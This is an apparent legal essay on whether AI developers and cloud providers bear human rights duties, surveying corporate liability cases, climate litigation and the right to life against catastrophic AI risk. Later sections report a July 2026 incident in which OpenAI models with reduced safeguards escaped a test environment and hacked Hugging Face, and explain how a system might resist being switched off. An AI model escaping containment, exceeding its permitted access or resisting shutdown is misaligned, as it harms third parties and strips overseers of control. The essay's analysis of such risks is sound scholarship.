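|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Residents would have to abandon their homes | Customers can change models, and change clouds more slowly | Losing the service does serious harm before a substitute is ready |
| Rules | Decrees | Terms of service and the model's trained behaviour | The terms settle who gets benefits, work or credit, and the state cannot override them |
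| Enforcement | Armed force | Suspending an account | Suspension cuts people off from income or medical care |
| Appeal | The group's own courts, if it has any | A complaints form, then the ordinary courts | The provider can ignore a court order |

No provider meets all four conditions. Model developers don't meet the first, because customers can switch to an open model that is only a few months behind. Cloud companies come closer to meeting them, because there are few large ones and moving a ministry's records and software to another cloud can take many months.

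In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had enforced its own terms against a state's military on human rights grounds. But its power was limited because the military could switch providers, and *The Guardian* reported that it planned to move the data to Amazon.

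It also matters whether the test is the ministry's ability to leave the developer or the claimant's. In Ghana, the claimant has to deal with this ministry even though the ministry could change suppliers. The better reading is probably that the ministry governs the claimant and has delegated part of that work to the developer, so Ghana's own duties apply. One could instead say that the developer governs the claimant whatever choices the ministry has, but the control argument is necessary only when the ministry cannot change suppliers either.

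By then a duty may do little good, because a company that meets all four conditions can already ignore courts. Under a theory the American lawyer Steven Ratner proposed in 2001, a company's duties grow with its ties to the government and to the people affected, and also depend on the right at stake. A cloud provider that hosts a country's hospital records would have to give notice before withdrawing, even if it was still far from resembling a government. Ratner's scale is more useful than a single threshold, but somebody has to decide where each company stands on it.

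### New rights instead of new duties

Yuval Shany, the former Human Rights Committee member who thought the Council's October resolution fell short, has focused on the rights themselves. He argued for a right to a human decision in a 2023 paper, and has since worked at Oxford on the idea of an international AI bill of rights.

A right of this kind would help the claimant in Ghana with proof. They would need only the ministry's file to show that no human reviewed their case, whereas showing discrimination requires evidence of how the model treats different ethnic groups, which the developer calls a trade secret. However, an official who approves whatever the model recommends may formally satisfy the rule.

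A new right in a treaty would also bind only states, unless legislation extended it to companies. The EU's data protection regulation applies to companies, and its Article 22 gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to Schufa, a German credit agency, and no one had to prove that Schufa resembled a government. The Court rejected Schufa's argument that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. It held that producing the score was itself the decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An AI developer that supplied such scores could expect the same ruling.

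### Would it make companies legitimate rulers?

A company that has the same duties as a government may also claim its powers. Human rights law allows states to restrict speech or privacy to protect public safety, if a law provides for the restriction and it is proportionate. A developer with a duty to protect life could argue that it must read every user's conversations to find the few who are planning an attack. It could also cite its treaty obligations to justify defying an elected government. A government that would rather not regulate could say that the company is now responsible.

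Governments also feared that binding rebels by treaty would give them legal status. Common Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions binds every party to a civil war, including rebels, so its drafters ended it by stating that its application does not affect the parties' legal status. A treaty on companies could include the same sentence. It could also impose far fewer duties than the 2003 Norms did. Without gaining authority over anyone, companies would have to avoid discrimination, not withdraw essential services suddenly, give reasons for their decisions, and accept independent review.

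That answers the worry about status fairly well, since Common Article 3 has applied to rebels for nearly eight decades without turning them into governments. It is a weaker answer to the worry about governments that shift the blame. A treaty can specify that the state keeps its own duties, as it does under the Guiding Principles, but a government that depends on the company for its payment system will still be tempted to leave the matter to the company.

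Direct duties would also need enforcement, which again depends on governments. States can give an international court power over companies. The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would let the African Court try companies for serious crimes, but it remains far short of the 15 ratifications it needs. If the United States did not join a treaty creating such a court, the court would have no American police to enforce its orders, and could reach an American developer only through its assets and customers in member countries. Some lawyers therefore rely on customary law, which needs no ratification, and ask national courts to apply it to companies.

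## Suing a company for human rights abuses

The best-known attempt to apply customary law to companies relied on an American statute from 1789. The Alien Tort Statute gives federal courts jurisdiction over a foreigner's claim for a tort, or civil wrong, "committed in violation of the law of nations". Lawyers hardly used it for almost 200 years. Then, in 1980, an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a police officer who had tortured a relative to death in Paraguay. Other foreign victims then filed suits, some against companies they accused of helping abusive governments.

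The Supreme Court narrowed the statute case by case:

| Case | Accusation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Sosa* (2004) | US agents arranged the abduction of a Mexican doctor | Courts may recognise a few new claims, with great caution |
| *Kiobel* (2013) | Shell helped Nigeria's military government to attack protesters | The statute does not reach violations outside the United States |
| *Jesner* (2018) | Jordan's Arab Bank moved money for groups that carried out attacks in Israel | Victims cannot sue foreign companies |
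| *Nestlé* (2021) | Nestlé and Cargill aided child slavery on Ivorian cocoa farms | General business decisions taken in the United States are not enough |

The U.S. Supreme Court left almost nothing of this route in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, had accused Cisco of developing surveillance technology that helped the authorities find and arrest them. Cisco said in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). In answer to *Kiobel* and *Nestlé*, the plaintiffs argued that much of the work had taken place in the United States.

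The Court decided the case on a different ground. It held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create any new claims under the statute, because only Congress should create rights to sue and because such cases always risk interfering with foreign policy. *Sosa* had left room for a small class of claims, but Justice Barrett wrote that "in truth, this class is a null set". The Court also held, by eight votes to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover people who only help a torturer (FBT Gibbons, *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*, 2026).

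An AI developer that tailored a model for a foreign secret police force would be in Cisco's position. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, criticised the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). Companies had a fair complaint about the old system. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) points out that these suits were expensive to defend and could last for years whatever their merits. Such delays were also bad for plaintiffs, and the Cisco case, which began in 2011, never reached a trial. Congress could still pass a statute allowing aiding-and-abetting claims, and victims can bring ordinary tort claims under state law.

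### Parent companies in England

English judges usually treat these cases as negligence claims, without asking whether a company broke international law. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued Vedanta and its Zambian subsidiary in London, alleging that a copper mine run by the subsidiary had polluted their water and farmland.

A parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's actions merely because it owns the subsidiary. But the UK Supreme Court held that a parent can owe its own duty of care to the victims if it took over, supervised or advised on the operation that harmed them. It may owe this duty even if it only claimed in published materials to supervise the operation. The Zambian villagers who brought the case could sue in England because they were unlikely to find the funding and experienced lawyers they needed in Zambia.

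Two years later, in *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell*, the same court let Nigerian communities sue Shell's parent company over oil spills, though they still had to prove their case. Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs* reports Shell's defence that thieves caused most of the damage and that alleged "systemic failings" cannot make the company liable for it.

Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and neither Supreme Court ruling decided whether a parent company had done wrong. The High Court went further in November 2025 and held the mining group BHP liable for a dam collapse in Brazil that killed 19 people. It applied Brazilian law and ruled ten years after the disaster.

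Frontier developers are less likely to harm people through a distant subsidiary than through a customer, such as the welfare ministry in Ghana. The reasoning in *Vedanta* could still apply by analogy, because a developer that publishes rules of use and promises to enforce them is claiming to supervise its customers. English law has also moved slightly towards holding sellers liable for harm their buyers cause. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal refused to throw out a widow's claim against a company that had helped to sell a ship, allegedly knowing that it would go to a dangerous scrapyard in Bangladesh, where her husband died. But if a developer's duty depends on its promises, it can reduce its exposure by promising less.

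### Customary law in Canada

Canadian courts treat customary international law as part of their own common law, unless a statute conflicts with it. Three Eritrean refugees relied on this when they sued Nevsun Resources, a mining company in Vancouver. They alleged that Eritrea had forced them to work at a mine in which Nevsun held a majority stake.

In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada decided by five votes to four that Eritrean workers' claims for slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity could go ahead. The majority thought it at least arguable that customary international law binds companies. This is the closest any top court has come to Clapham's view that companies can have direct human rights obligations. But Nevsun settled later that year, so no court tested the idea at trial.

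Suing under customary international law suits only the gravest abuses, because customary law covers only rules that nearly all states accept. Forced labour in a data-labelling operation would probably qualify, but a claim over a refused loan, a leaked medical record or a reckless product release would be much harder to bring.

### The duty of care in *Milieudefensie v. Shell*

In the Netherlands, a claimant can sue a company for an ordinary civil wrong and use human rights to help show that the company acted unlawfully. Human rights do not generally bind private parties towards one another, but the Dutch Civil Code makes it unlawful to break unwritten standards of proper social conduct, and judges may use human rights to decide what those standards require. Lawyers call this indirect horizontal effect.

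Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and several other groups used this argument against Shell. On 26 May 2021 the District Court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the net carbon emissions linked to its business by 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019. The order covered Shell's own operations, the energy it buys, and the emissions of its suppliers and customers, which make up about 95% of the total. Shell had to achieve the cut in its own operations and make a serious effort to achieve it among its business partners. The judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life, and on the UN Guiding Principles, which are soft law and not enforceable on their own.

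The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order against Shell on 12 November but kept much of the reasoning behind it. It held that companies like Shell have a duty to limit emissions even where no statute requires it. The duty depends on how severe the danger is, how much the company contributed to it and how much the company can do about it. The court rejected Shell's argument that only a legislature could weigh the interests involved, because neither the EU nor the Dutch legislature had declared that complying with existing rules was enough. It also let the groups sue on behalf of everyone living in the Netherlands. In *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, Nollkaemper warns against reading the judgment as a finding that companies have no such obligations.

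The court struck out the 45% figure because it is a worldwide average for all sectors, and a single company may reasonably be above or below it. If Shell sold gas to a factory that used to burn coal, for example, Shell's emissions would rise while the world's might fall. Estimates for oil alone ranged from a 28.5% cut to a 51.7% cut, and the court would not turn a disputed and changing forecast into a legal standard for one company. In the court's view, the precautionary principle did not help the claimants because it deals with uncertainty about the effects of an activity, and the uncertainty here was about which standard to apply.

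A court can issue an order against future conduct only if a breach is threatened, and Shell already planned to cut emissions from its own operations by slightly more than the claimants asked. The court found that an order covering the fuel customers burn might achieve nothing. Other companies had produced about two thirds of that fuel, so Shell could comply by no longer reselling it, and another trader would take over the sales. Shell's expert pointed to the 2001 bankruptcy of the energy trader Enron, which had affected the spot oil market for only a few months.

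The case went to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) still argues that a specific percentage has a solid legal basis, and Shell (2026) believes the appeal judges were right. The Supreme Court will review the law and the reasoning, not the facts. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

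In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed a second, narrower suit against Shell, over its plans to produce more gas and not to reduce its oil production (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands NGO files lawsuit against Shell*, 2026). The appeal judges in the first case had remarked that Shell's investments in new fields might conflict with its duty, but they did not have to decide the point. In France, a Paris court ruled on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, 2026). If European judges keep to that approach, an AI developer will find it hard to argue that it has no responsibility for what customers do with its model.

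### Claims against Meta and two AI companies

The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, suffered mass killings and expulsions in the 2010s. Two Rohingya women sued Meta in California on behalf of other Rohingya. They alleged that hateful posts on Facebook had incited attacks on their villages, and that Meta had designed the platform to encourage such posts. Meta had conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using Facebook to incite violence.

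The lower court dismissed the suit before reaching the facts. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (28 April 2026) upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what other people post. The plaintiffs had also argued that foreign law should apply instead of Section 230. internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* (2026) considers that argument closed for now, though the majority left the constitutional question open.

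One of the three judges, Marsha Berzon, agreed only because precedent bound her. She would otherwise have limited the immunity to traditional publishing decisions and excluded the promotion of content (Daily Journal, *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*). The plaintiffs asked a larger panel of the court to reconsider, and Meta opposed the request in June (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Other claims about product design are doing better. In August the same court let about 2,400 suits over social media addiction proceed without ruling on Section 230 (Stanciuc 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

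Section 230 may protect AI developers less, because it covers content that somebody else provides and a model generates its own answers. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go forward. The judge treated the app as a product for some of the claims and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. The company settled in January 2026.

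A case about hiring is closer to the dominance scenario. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and every one turned him down. In 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that Workday could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent. A year later she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Mobley did not need to rely on human rights treaties, because American statutes already protect the same interest.

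### Claimant, cause and money

Mobley's case suits a court because he is an identifiable person with a definite loss, and the defendant can pay. His claim is hard to prove because the company holds the evidence of how its software ranks applicants. American plaintiffs can force a company to hand over documents before trial, which makes such claims much easier to prove. The EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software and ease proof in complex cases, but the revised rules apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

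Suing over an accident is harder. Before it happens, nobody has a loss to sue over. Afterwards, investigators may be unable to tell which developer's model was involved, particularly if the attacker used an open-weight model on a private machine. Even if they can, the damage may be too large for anyone to pay. If a pandemic that began with a model's help killed a million people and a court awarded $1 million for each of them, the bill would be $1 trillion, about as much as the world spends on AI chips and data centres in a year.

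Economists call a defendant that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". The threat of damages gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond the value of its assets. If one million deaths would bankrupt a company, ten million would cost it no more. In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy. Courts would award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers paid for the risk they took as well as the harm they caused. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a candidate. But a jury would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and experts disagree about such probabilities. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

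In the takeover scenario, damages would be irrelevant because people who control the police can ignore a judgment and may be able to replace the judges.

### Orders before the harm

Damages come too late to prevent a catastrophe, so the better remedy is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. But in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, so a small chance of disaster is not enough.

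An odder American case is closer to the fear about AI. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear gave them no right to sue. Physicists had good reasons to dismiss that danger, whereas many AI researchers take the danger from AI seriously. An American judge would still ask how imminent the injury was.

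Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, also lost under German law in 2025, when he sued the energy company RWE to make it help pay for protection against a glacial lake above his town. Burgers explains in *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven* that his claim failed because he could not prove that his house was in real danger over the next thirty years. The court's experts had put the chance of a flood reaching it at about 1%. Many people worried about AI would consider a 1% risk of catastrophe intolerable, but a court that applied the same threshold would not act on it.

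The Shell litigation is still the best model, because it concerned a danger to a whole population and the claimants could sue before any flood occurred. The table applies the appeal court's reasoning to a hypothetical suit by a Dutch campaign group against a frontier developer.

| Issue | Shell | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Groups, for all Dutch residents | Probably the same, since a pandemic would threaten all of them |
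| The danger | Beyond dispute | Experts disagree about its likelihood |
| What to order | No agreed percentage for one company | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Threat of a breach | None where Shell's own plan met the demand | Hard to show while a developer follows a strong safety framework |
| Would it help? | Other traders would sell the same fuel | Rivals would build similar models |

A demand to stop building powerful models would probably fail because the campaigners would need evidence that a pause by one company would reduce the total risk. The developer would say that a competitor was only months behind.

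A demand for specific precautions has better prospects. Suppose a developer's agents have already escaped from one test, and the company plans to run another with internet access. A judge could forbid the test until outside specialists have checked the containment. The judge would not have to set a percentage, and the order would prevent an escape from this company's servers whatever its rivals did. The earlier escape would be evidence of a threatened breach. A developer's failure to follow its own framework would also be evidence, although the Hague judges did not think that Shell's habit of weakening its targets was enough by itself.

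An American developer would also contest the court's jurisdiction. Shell had its headquarters in The Hague when the case began, and on appeal it dropped its objection to Dutch law. A court that accepted jurisdiction could back its order with daily penalties, though it could collect them only from the developer's European assets. Campaigners would also have to know about the test. Only a frontier developer's staff, and perhaps a regulator, would know in time about most of what happens inside the company.

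## The right to life and the risk of catastrophe

A lawsuit against a company usually has to wait until somebody has suffered a loss. The state's duty to protect life starts earlier, because a government can breach it by leaving a deadly activity unregulated, even if nobody has died yet. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply this duty to human extinction. They are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and they conclude that international law already obliges states to regulate the development of AI. Their argument has four steps:

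1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely that is, but the chance is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty about the risk is no excuse for doing nothing.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people against threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development.

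They use human rights law partly because committees and courts already hear human rights complaints, whereas a claimant who relied on precaution alone would struggle to find a tribunal with jurisdiction. They leave the content of the regulation to other researchers.

### A chance above zero

The first step combines the control problem, which is how people could stop a system more capable than they are, with the alignment problem, which is how to give it goals that match theirs. Whatever its goal, a system will achieve more of it if nobody can switch it off and if it has more computing power. A system whose developer specified its goal badly may therefore resist its operators without being hostile to them. Druzin and colleagues fear that people would get only one attempt at solving these problems, because a mistake could leave nobody able to correct it.

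The paper accepts that most of the worried experts do not claim that extinction is likely. Its evidence includes a 2022 survey of language researchers, over a third of whom thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. The paper then says that the same people put the odds of extinction at 10% or more, but this confuses them with the machine learning researchers in a separate survey. Nearly half of that second group gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 10% chance, and the median answer was 5%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at about 0.4%.

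None of these estimates is zero, but a nonzero probability is a weak threshold, since it would also cover the black hole that two men in Hawaii feared the particle accelerator near Geneva would create. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea set a better threshold in 2011, when it required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". AI meets this threshold fairly easily, because researchers can describe how the harm would come about and many leading scientists take it seriously.

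### Whether precaution is a legal duty

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures "to prevent environmental degradation". Treaties on the climate, the sea, biodiversity and chemicals contain similar rules, and the EU's courts have extended the principle to health and consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues infer that the principle now covers any existential risk.

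The appeal to precaution is the weakest step in the paper's argument, as some of the sources in its footnotes suggest. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Arie Trouwborst, an environmental lawyer, concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach may help to interpret a treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof. That ruling is an obstacle to the paper's suggestion that developers should have to prove their products safe before selling them.

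The two climate opinions of 2025 help, but only by analogy. The International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to how careful a state must be in preventing serious environmental harm, and it said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. The Inter-American Court went further, declaring by a narrow majority a peremptory norm, which no treaty can override, against conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends. If a state must not let companies destroy the conditions for life by burning oil, it would be inconsistent to let them do so with AI. But neither court was considering AI, and a judge could limit both opinions to the environment.

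The legal case that governments may take precautions is stronger than the case that they must. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. So if a country blocked a foreign AI model as too dangerous and faced a trade complaint, it would not have to show that most scientists agreed.

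### What companies owe

The state's duty to respect life forbids it to kill arbitrarily, so any killing must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The duty covers AI that governments build or use, for instance in weapons. Druzin and colleagues point out that no aim could make extinction proportionate.

They conclude that private developers have no legal obligation under international human rights law to take precautions against AI as an existential threat, whereas Andrew Clapham argued that human rights bind companies directly. In their view, the law may one day bind companies directly, but "that point has not been reached yet".

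The argument therefore depends on the state's duty to protect. In the accident scenario, the claim would be against the government that let the developer go ahead. If that government does nothing, or if its officials are partners in a takeover, people have nobody else to hold responsible under the right to life. The argument doesn't apply to the dominance scenario unless dependence on the supplier leads to deaths.

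Individual executives are slightly more exposed, because the state's duty to investigate deaths extends to prosecuting those at fault. Druzin and colleagues argue that designers should bear more responsibility if they build a system knowing they cannot predict what it will do.

A state's duty to protect life covers threats that don't come from people. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for failing to protect a town from mudslides. The duty can also extend to threats to people abroad. In General Comment No. 36, its 2018 reading of the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee tells states to regulate companies based in their territory if the companies' activities have a direct and foreseeable impact on lives abroad. The Committee's reading matters for the United States, which has ratified the Covenant that the Committee supervises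 but is outside the jurisdiction of both regional courts.

### From immediate risks to foreseeable ones

The strictest test of how certain and how close a danger must be comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988 a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family said the police had ignored the warning signs. The European Court held that the police would have breached the right to life only if they knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person, and it found no breach. A claim about extinction fails this test because it identifies no particular person and nobody can say when the danger will arrive.

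The Court was strict because police cannot guard everyone and human behaviour is hard to predict. Those reasons are weaker for an industry that a government can license and inspect. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993, which killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The Court found a violation and held that rules for dangerous activities must govern their "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision", whoever runs them. A law on frontier AI could cover the same five points. But the case differs from AI in that the Turkish authorities had a report about one tip and one well-understood gas, and the people in danger lived next to it.

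The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (30 January 2025) is more useful for AI because the science was incomplete. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste, mostly on private land, in an area around Naples and Caserta. The area has about 2.9 million people, according to the Court's press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025). Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the Court, reports that this was the first pollution case in which the judges found a violation of the right to life.

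The European Court of Human Rights did not require proof of a link between the waste and any particular applicant's cancer, although Italy argued that nobody had proved one. The authorities had known about the general risk since the 1990s, and one of their main duties was to investigate it. If uncertainty removed that duty, a state could avoid it by not investigating.

That reasoning applies well to frontier models that a government has never examined, but less well to extinction, because the uncertainty is of a different kind. In the Italian case, nobody denied that dioxins and heavy metals can kill, and the open question was whom they had harmed. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. The Court also kept the requirement of a "real and imminent" risk, meaning one that is serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable, and close in both place and time. The applicants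 met this requirement because they had lived amid the pollution for years.

Climate cases deal with slower dangers. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of older Swiss women persuaded the European Court that Switzerland's climate policy was inadequate, although most of the harm lay decades ahead. The Court based its decision on the right to private and family life and did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. It could rely on a scientific consensus and on emissions targets that Switzerland had set and missed. AI claimants have no comparable consensus or targets to cite.

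General Comment No. 36 sets the lowest threshold. It requires states to act against "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if no death results, and does not require the threats to be immediate. Druzin and colleagues argue that distant threats count, citing the Committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders, who feared that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. However, the Committee rejected the right-to-life claim, partly because 10 to 15 years left the government time to protect the islanders or move them, though it found that Australia had violated other rights. Someone bringing a claim over AI would have to argue that a dangerous system might not give the government that much warning.

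Under the same General Comment, states must take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including their acquisition by non-state actors. If a model can give a terrorist group real help in making a pathogen, a state that lets a company release it without safeguards seems to breach this duty. This argument avoids the dispute about probability, because a claimant would need to show what the model can do, which can be tested, and would not need to take a view on whether machines will escape human control.

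### Eight million expected deaths

If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 8 million. An official ranking hazards by expected deaths would put AI near the top.

A human rights court would probably not consider the total expected deaths, because it asks about the danger to the applicant. Her own risk is one in a thousand, however many other people share it. The Peruvian farmer who sued RWE lost because his flood risk was only about 1% over thirty years.

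Safety regulators consider how many people an accident could kill. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a one in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industrial hazard may impose on a member of the public. A 0.1% risk spread evenly over a decade equals that limit. For accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once, the regulator has proposed a separate limit of one in 5,000 a year. It has not published a limit for accidents that could kill everyone.

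International law on preventing harm across borders also multiplies likelihood by scale. The 2001 draft articles by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on codifying the law, define a risk of significant harm to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The International Court of Justice likewise considered probability and severity together in its climate opinion. A 0.1% risk of extinction easily qualifies under this approach. But this is law between states, so an individual cannot invoke it. The draft articles also cover only harm through "physical consequences", and lawyers would dispute whether harm from software meets that test.

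| Authority | What it requires | A 0.1% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| *Osman* | real and immediate risk to an identified person | fails |
| *Öneryıldız* | dangerous activity whose risk the authorities knew or should have known | might pass, if judges accept that building frontier AI is inherently dangerous |
| *Cannavacciuolo* | serious, genuine, ascertainable risk, close in place and time | probably fails, though a duty to investigate might survive |
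| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | serious long-term harm that science has established | probably fails without a consensus |
| General Comment No. 36 | reasonably foreseeable threat to life | probably passes |
| Duty to prevent cross-border harm | probability and severity taken together | passes, if the duty covers AI |

General Comment No. 36 is therefore the best authority an individual could cite, and the duty to prevent cross-border harm is the best one for a government.

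The expected number of deaths also depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk the judge accepts. The median estimate in the survey of machine learning researchers, 5%, gives 400 million deaths, while a sceptic's estimate of one in a million gives 8,000. No court could base an order on such a wide range, and the Hague judges refused to do so for Shell with a much narrower one. A court could more easily ask whether the government had investigated the danger, as the judges did in *Cannavacciuolo*, without settling on a figure.

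### The escape of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an internal test called ExploitGym. The models became "hyperfocused" on the task and went to "extreme lengths" to get the solution. They escaped what *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a locked-down test environment, then moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident".

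This changes what a state "knew or ought to have known". Before July, a government could treat an escape from testing as hypothetical, but a leading developer has now confirmed one. That puts governments on notice, much as the expert report in Istanbul did about the gas. They also cannot easily claim to have missed the news. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

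The incident is weak evidence that AI could cause extinction, because nobody died and the models were trying to pass a test, not to hurt anyone. But it shows that a model can leave a test and attack an outside organisation that had no part in it. If the next target were a hospital network, patients could die.

A claimant would therefore do better to complain about that narrower risk, which concerns a known activity at a handful of companies and could happen again at any time. The claim would be that the government still lets developers run hacking tests with reduced safeguards and no outside check on the containment. *Öneryıldız* fits that claim far better than one about the end of humanity. The reduced safeguards strengthen the claim. OpenAI could say that the test did not represent its public products, but the state would need to regulate the test itself.

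### Victims, living and unborn

It can be hard to establish who may complain about a danger to everyone, because the European Court hears only victims and refuses complaints on behalf of the general public. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough, and allowed only their association to proceed.

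In *Cannavacciuolo*, the European Court of Human Rights declined to extend that exception for associations beyond climate change. It also rejected claims from nine people because they, or the relatives they had lost, had lived outside the 90 municipalities on Italy's official list. Some of those places were surrounded by listed municipalities, but the judges said they lacked evidence that the pollution had reached those places. A claimant who faces only the same danger as everyone else therefore has poor prospects. National courts may be more generous, as the Dutch courts were when they let campaign groups represent the whole population against Shell.

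International law acknowledges future generations but gives them few rights. General Comment No. 36 refers to the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life, and the International Court of Justice uses fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules. But in *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court said that states' legal obligations extend to people now alive.

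Extinction is also a harder case than climate change for claims on behalf of future people. Climate change leaves them worse off, but extinction means that they never exist, so it is difficult to say whose right the state would have violated. Some philosophers think the loss of those future lives would be the worst part of the catastrophe. A lawyer does not have to settle that question, because a right-to-life claim can rest on the 8 billion people alive today.

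### Precaution against delay

Opponents of regulation say that precaution applies to delaying AI as well. John McGinnis, an American law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain but there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues more broadly that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because acting and not acting both carry risks.

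The objection has force even if saving lives is all that matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI could prevent 1% of those deaths through better medicine. A one-year delay would then mean 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. To make up for that, the delay would have to cut a 0.1% risk of extinction to 0.0925%. A year of serious safety work might well achieve that, but nobody can measure such a small change.

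Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which they read as choosing the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, not weighing safety against profit. They add that Sunstein himself makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, for which he would accept a large margin of safety.

This is a good answer to anyone who cites Sunstein against all AI regulation. It answers the arithmetic less well, because someone still has to choose the level of safety, and the benefits count in that choice. European judges leave the choice largely to governments and will not impose a "disproportionate burden" on them. The right to life also supports both sides. General Comment No. 36 lists deadly diseases among the threats that states should address, so a government that stopped all medical AI would have to justify its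 decision.

In practice the conflict is often smaller than the debate suggests, because many precautions take little time. An outside check of containment before a hacking test might take a few weeks, and it would not delay a project to design new antibiotics. The tradeoff is difficult only for a long general pause, which the right to life probably does not require. Druzin and colleagues themselves argue for a duty to regulate AI development, not to stop it.

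### Red lines and the end of 2026

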